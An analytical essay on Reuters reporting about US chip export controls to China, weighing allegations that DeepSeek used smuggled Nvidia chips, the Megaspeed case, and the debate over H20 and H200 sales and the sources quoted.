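DeepSeek has faced more allegations about banned chips since June 2025. In December 2025 a report accused it of using smuggled Nvidia chips. Two months later, Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) carried a more specific accusation from an anonymous senior Trump administration official. The official said that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips, which were probably at its data centre in Inner Mongolia. Reuters wrote that this "could represent a violation" of export controls. Copies of the story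 credit only Reuters, so it should not be attributed to Martina.

If true, the February accusation is more serious than the one about H100s because it places the chips inside China, so DeepSeek could not simply have been renting them abroad. The official declined to say how the government knew or how DeepSeek got the chips. Nvidia declined to comment, according to an earlier version of the report, Reuters' *DeepSeek Used Nvidia's Blackwell Chips to Train AI Models Says US Official* (2026).

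The official also expected DeepSeek to remove technical traces of the American chips from the model. That makes the claim hard to test, because a model without traces would be consistent both with DeepSeek not using the chips and with it removing the evidence. The new accusations make it more likely that DeepSeek had restricted chips of some kind, but they don't confirm how many H100s it had in 2025.

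In April 2026, Raphael Satter reported for Reuters on a State Department cable about the copying of American AI models. The usual method is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Distillation doesn't require smuggled chips. The cable is therefore relevant to the belief that DeepSeek's abilities relied heavily on US technology, but not to the claims about H100s or shell companies.

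The allegation about shell companies has advanced least. By June 2025 there were already signs that restricted chips were being diverted through Southeast Asia. Singapore had charged three men with fraud that February, in a case that local media linked to the movement of Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. Malaysia was investigating whether an unnamed Chinese company was training language models there on Nvidia servers, and whether this broke any Malaysian law.

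The largest case since then concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips, which also rents computing power to Chinese customers. The Commerce Department had been investigating it since 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, the month of the exclusive, according to a government statement in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist* that the department blacklisted Megaspeed in November 2026, so American companies now need a licence to sell it technology. The case makes the route the official described more plausible, but it does not show that DeepSeek used that route, and the official named no company to check against the investigation.

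## Stories built on named critics and analysts

Readers can at least find out who employs a named critic and whether the critic's earlier predictions came true, which they cannot do for the official behind the DeepSeek exclusive. Martina has written at least two stories built on named critics of US-China policy, one on Trump's tariffs and one on a diplomat's comparison of China with the Cold War, but neither is about chips. Three other Reuters stories quote critics of chip sales to China, but two have other reporters' bylines and copies of the third don't name a reporter.

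### The tariff analysis of April 2025

On 2 April 2025 President Trump announced a 10% tariff on all imports, with higher rates for dozens of countries. China's was 34%, Taiwan's 32% and the European Union's 20%. Within two days Chen, Martina and Brunnstrom published an analysis suggesting that Trump "may have undercut his own administration's strategy" towards China.

The reporters made the suggestion themselves but left most of the argument to the people they quoted. The administration was trying to deter China by promising a bigger military presence in the Indo-Pacific and more support for Taiwan. That strategy depends on partners in the region, which the tariffs also hit. Joe Mazur, an analyst at the consultancy Trivium, said the tariffs gave other countries a reason to "mend fences with China". Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies feared that the US would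 sacrifice larger economic advantages for manufacturing jobs and "end up quite isolated".

Christopher Beddor, of the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics, disagreed with others in the story who thought Beijing would gain. He said that damage to the American economy could be as bad for China as tariffs on Chinese goods. The White House National Security Council did not immediately respond, so the reporters quoted Trump's claim, in his announcement, that opponents' predictions about trade had been "totally wrong" for 30 years. That might answer economists, but it does not address the point about allies.

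Craig Singleton, of the hawkish Foundation for Defense of Democracies, expected Beijing to avoid a sweeping tariff response, but he was proved wrong almost immediately, when China matched the 34% US tariff on 4 April. His other prediction, that Xi Jinping would "bet Trump blinks first", has held up better. China restricted exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the return of H20 sales was part of negotiations over rare earths and magnets, according to Freifeld's *Top Republican on China panel objects to resumption of Nvidia H20 chip*.

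The trade war does seem to have weakened US policy on China, by turning the chip controls into something to bargain with. None of the analysts predicted this; they worried about losing allies. Finer (2026), a deputy national security adviser under Biden, told Congress in *Written Statement of Jon Finer* that the Biden administration had refused to link chip controls to trade. But the Trump administration also had commercial reasons for allowing the sales, so the rare earths may not have been decisive.

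The warning about allies is harder to judge. The US relies on the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan for chips and chipmaking machines, and the tariffs covered all four. Pottinger (2026), in *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party*, complained that Dutch and Japanese firms could still sell and service equipment in China in ways American firms could not, but that gap is older than the tariffs. Beijing's leverage has also had limits. Stan (2026), in *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs*, reported that Washington restricted the renting of chips abroad in November 2026, days before Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen and with the deadline for a minerals deal approaching.

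### "The Cold War pales in comparison"

On 18 September 2024 Kurt Campbell, then deputy secretary of state, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that "the Cold War pales in comparison to the multifaceted challenges that China presents". The Japan Times lists the Reuters report under Martina's name. Free Malaysia Today published the full text without a byline as *US says challenges posed by China exceed those of Cold War* (2024).

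Campbell said the challenge was "not just" military but extended to technology and the Global South. Most of the specifics in the story are military, however. Campbell called faster warship production the highest priority for the next decade. He also said that Chinese support for Russia's defence industry came "from the very top", and that Russia was repaying it with submarine and missile technology. The longest passage on technology is about sharing more of it with Britain and Australia.

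The story does not explore how a challenge can be broader than the Cold War without being more dangerous. It quotes no historian and does not compare the nuclear risks. "Analysts and members of the US Congress" had increasingly spoken of a new style of cold war, according to the story, which names none of them. It does note that President Biden was not seeking a cold war.

The Reuters copy has no Chinese reply, partly because Beijing did not respond until the next day. A foreign ministry spokesman then said the remarks "disregard facts", according to WebJosh's *China the top challenge in U.S. history* (2024), a repost of a news report. The same report describes Campbell as an architect of a 15-year effort to turn US foreign policy towards Asia. Readers of the Reuters copy would not have known that the official who ranked China as a greater challenge than the Cold War had argued for years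 that it deserved more attention.

### Who wrote the stories on H20 and H200 sales

Karen Freifeld has the sole byline on the July 2025 report of Representative John Moolenaar's objection to H20 sales. Freifeld and Alper wrote *Nvidia chip sales to China sparks US security concerns*, the December 2025 report on reactions to the H200 decision. BusinessWorld's version of the January 2026 hearing report, *Trump's greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*, credits only Reuters, as does a later version in Air Freight News. There is no basis for crediting Martina with any of these three reports.

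### Would the sales help China's army or hurt Huawei?

In a letter to Lutnick, Moolenaar called the original ban on the H20 "the right call". The H20 is much slower than Nvidia's best chips, but Freifeld noted that it is still competitive at inference, the work of running a finished model for users. Moolenaar also argued that the chip outperformed anything Huawei could make at scale. Nvidia replied that America wins when the world builds on its technology.

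Matt Pottinger, who was deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told the January hearing that selling Nvidia's H200 chip to China would "supercharge Beijing's military modernization". His written testimony lists nuclear weapons, cyber warfare and biowarfare, among other things, but gives no example of the Chinese army using a particular chip. Michael Kratsios, the White House's top technology adviser, defended the sales before another House committee on the same day. The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* reports that Kratsios, asked about nuclear weapon design and military logistics, said China already had chips that could do such work. That weakens the claim that the H200 would give the army an entirely new ability, but it is a poor answer to the worry about quantity, because a country short of computing power can do more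 of everything with more chips.

David Sacks, who led the White House's AI policy, argued that if Chinese companies could buy good American chips, Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers would have less reason to redouble their efforts to catch up. Lutnick put it more crudely in July 2025, saying the US should get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack" (Fortune, 2025). In December, Nvidia accused critics of serving the same end as America's foreign competitors, according to Alper's *Warren Wants Jensen Huang to Testify on H200 Sales to China*.

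Pottinger called the addiction argument a "fantasy", and Stewart Baker, a former National Security Agency official, called it "a delusion". The two sides disagree about whether Huawei is held back by a lack of customers or a lack of factories. Nvidia's sales slow Huawei down if they take customers it needs. But if Huawei is short of factories, it will sell every chip it can make regardless, and Nvidia's chips add to China's total.

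The evidence mostly supports the second view. Pottinger quotes Tencent's chief scientist as saying that "the main bottleneck is production capacity", and cites nearly $70 billion in new Chinese chip subsidies. Wei Shaojun, of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, told state media that the purpose of importing technology was "to catch up better".

Sacks's side also has some support. Experts told the news agency AFP that tighter US restrictions were giving Beijing more incentive to develop its own chips, even while they cut access in the short term (*US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs*, 2026). Hale's *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (2026) covered a report that Chinese companies had benefited from the restrictions. These findings show that bans encourage Chinese chipmakers, but they don't show that sales would discourage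 them, which Sacks's argument requires.

Beijing's behaviour was awkward for both camps. In the week of the hearing, Chinese customs authorities told agents that the H200 could not enter the country. By 24 February Nvidia had sold none there, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Beijing later approved purchases, Freifeld, Cherney and Mo reported in *Nvidia gets Beijing's nod for H200 chip sales*. Its ability to keep Chinese companies waiting for months suggests that China would not easily become addicted to the chips. But during those months, legal sales of the H200 were not supercharging anything either. James Mulvenon, an expert on the Chinese military whom Freifeld and Alper count among the China hawks, had expected the gains from the sales to be "transitory" because China did not intend to depend on Nvidia.

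As of September 2025, China hawks in Congress had largely avoided challenging Trump's deals, according to Axios' *Congress blinks on AI and China national security fears* (2025). By November 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson saw a growing consensus for limiting chip exports, and lawmakers were pressing for at least four bills, as Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reports. In between, Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after allegations involving a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. He was back by the end of the month after Trump vouched for him, according to Nash's *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (2026). The scandal strengthened the hawks but did not settle whether chip sales slow Huawei down.

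### The conditions on H200 sales and Finer's doubts

The January 2026 rule's 50% cap on sales to China applies to total processing performance rather than to a simple count of chips, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explains. JD Supra's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* goes through the other conditions:

- The exporter must certify that American orders will not face delays and that the sale will not take up factory capacity needed for American customers.
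- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.
- The exporter must confirm that the chips will not go to banned parties or to restricted military, intelligence or weapons uses.
- The exporter must describe how the Chinese recipient checks its own customers.

Nvidia can confirm the first of these from its own order books, and the laboratory can check the second. The last two depend on what happens inside China. Finer told the hearing that the rules would give the Commerce Department a lot of new work and rely on Chinese buyers to tell the truth about their customers. Pottinger thought the ban on military use would be "very, very difficult, if not impossible, to enforce", according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026).

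Both of Finer's doubts look reasonable now. Legis1 reports that in July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department called its enforcement unit overburdened while asking Congress for $215 million more. At the January hearing, Brian Mast, the House Foreign Affairs chairman, had praised the "know your customer" provisions as "significant". Ten months later he alleged that two companies in Nvidia's licence applications were fake.

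Kratsios had also said that a Chinese company could not buy H200s for a data centre in Malaysia. But if Chris McGuire is right, overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies were already buying Blackwell chips, which are better than H200s.

### How the coverage presents the competition

Two stories are too few to generalize about who gets quoted, but these two differ in their sources. In the tariff analysis, Mazur, a private analyst, is quoted first, and most of the others quoted come from think tanks and research firms. The only person quoted from a Chinese institution is Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, who said Beijing was "not deliberately being provocative". In the Cold War story, Campbell is quoted first and provides nearly all the quotations. Neither story directly quotes a Chinese official or company, or quotes anyone sceptical of chip controls.

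The word "race" appears in neither. The committee put "AI Arms Race" in the title of the January hearing, and the witnesses Pottinger and Finer used "race" in their written statements. Reuters used the phrase "winning the AI race" only when paraphrasing Pottinger. The South China Morning Post's report, which The Star carried, used it in the reporter's own description of the hearing's purpose. Huang, on the other side of the argument, had told the Financial Times that China was "going to win the AI race".

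Martina's two stories do not mention AI accidents or loss of human control over AI systems, but they are not about AI. The DeepSeek exclusive is about AI, but none of its six allegations concerns either danger. Pottinger and Finer did not raise loss of control in their written statements either. Reuters came closer in its 2025 report on Chinese robot dogs and drone swarms. The copy in the Taipei Times (2025) says Chinese defence leaders had promised to keep weapons under human control, amid fears of "unchecked deployment of AI-powered munitions". In the other stories, the danger is that China will have better AI, and nobody asks whether the AI itself might be dangerous.

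Relying on Washington sources arguably tilts this coverage. Singleton comments in both the Pentagon list story and the tariff analysis, and Pottinger chairs the China programme at Singleton's think tank. Anonymous officials' claims can also reach Congress through the reporting. A letter to Lutnick about H200 sales, published by the Senate Banking Committee, has a footnote citing Martina and Nellis's DeepSeek exclusive, which reported one anonymous official's account.

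The defence of these stories is that Washington is having this argument, and reporting it means quoting the people who take part. They do not all agree, even within a party. Nellis reported that the top Democrat on the House Select Committee on China has signalled openness to selling China Nvidia's older Hopper chips, which include the H200. The tariff analysis, which Laurie Chen reported from Beijing, was also critical of US policy.

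I give more weight to a comparison of two reports from the day of the January hearing. The South China Morning Post covered the critics, but also Kratsios, a White House adviser who defended the policy in Congress that day, and Rich McCormick, a Republican who welcomed the sales. The copies of the Reuters story mention neither man, though the later one adds replies from Nvidia and the Chinese embassy. They give Sacks's argument one sentence, followed immediately by Pottinger calling it a "fantasy".
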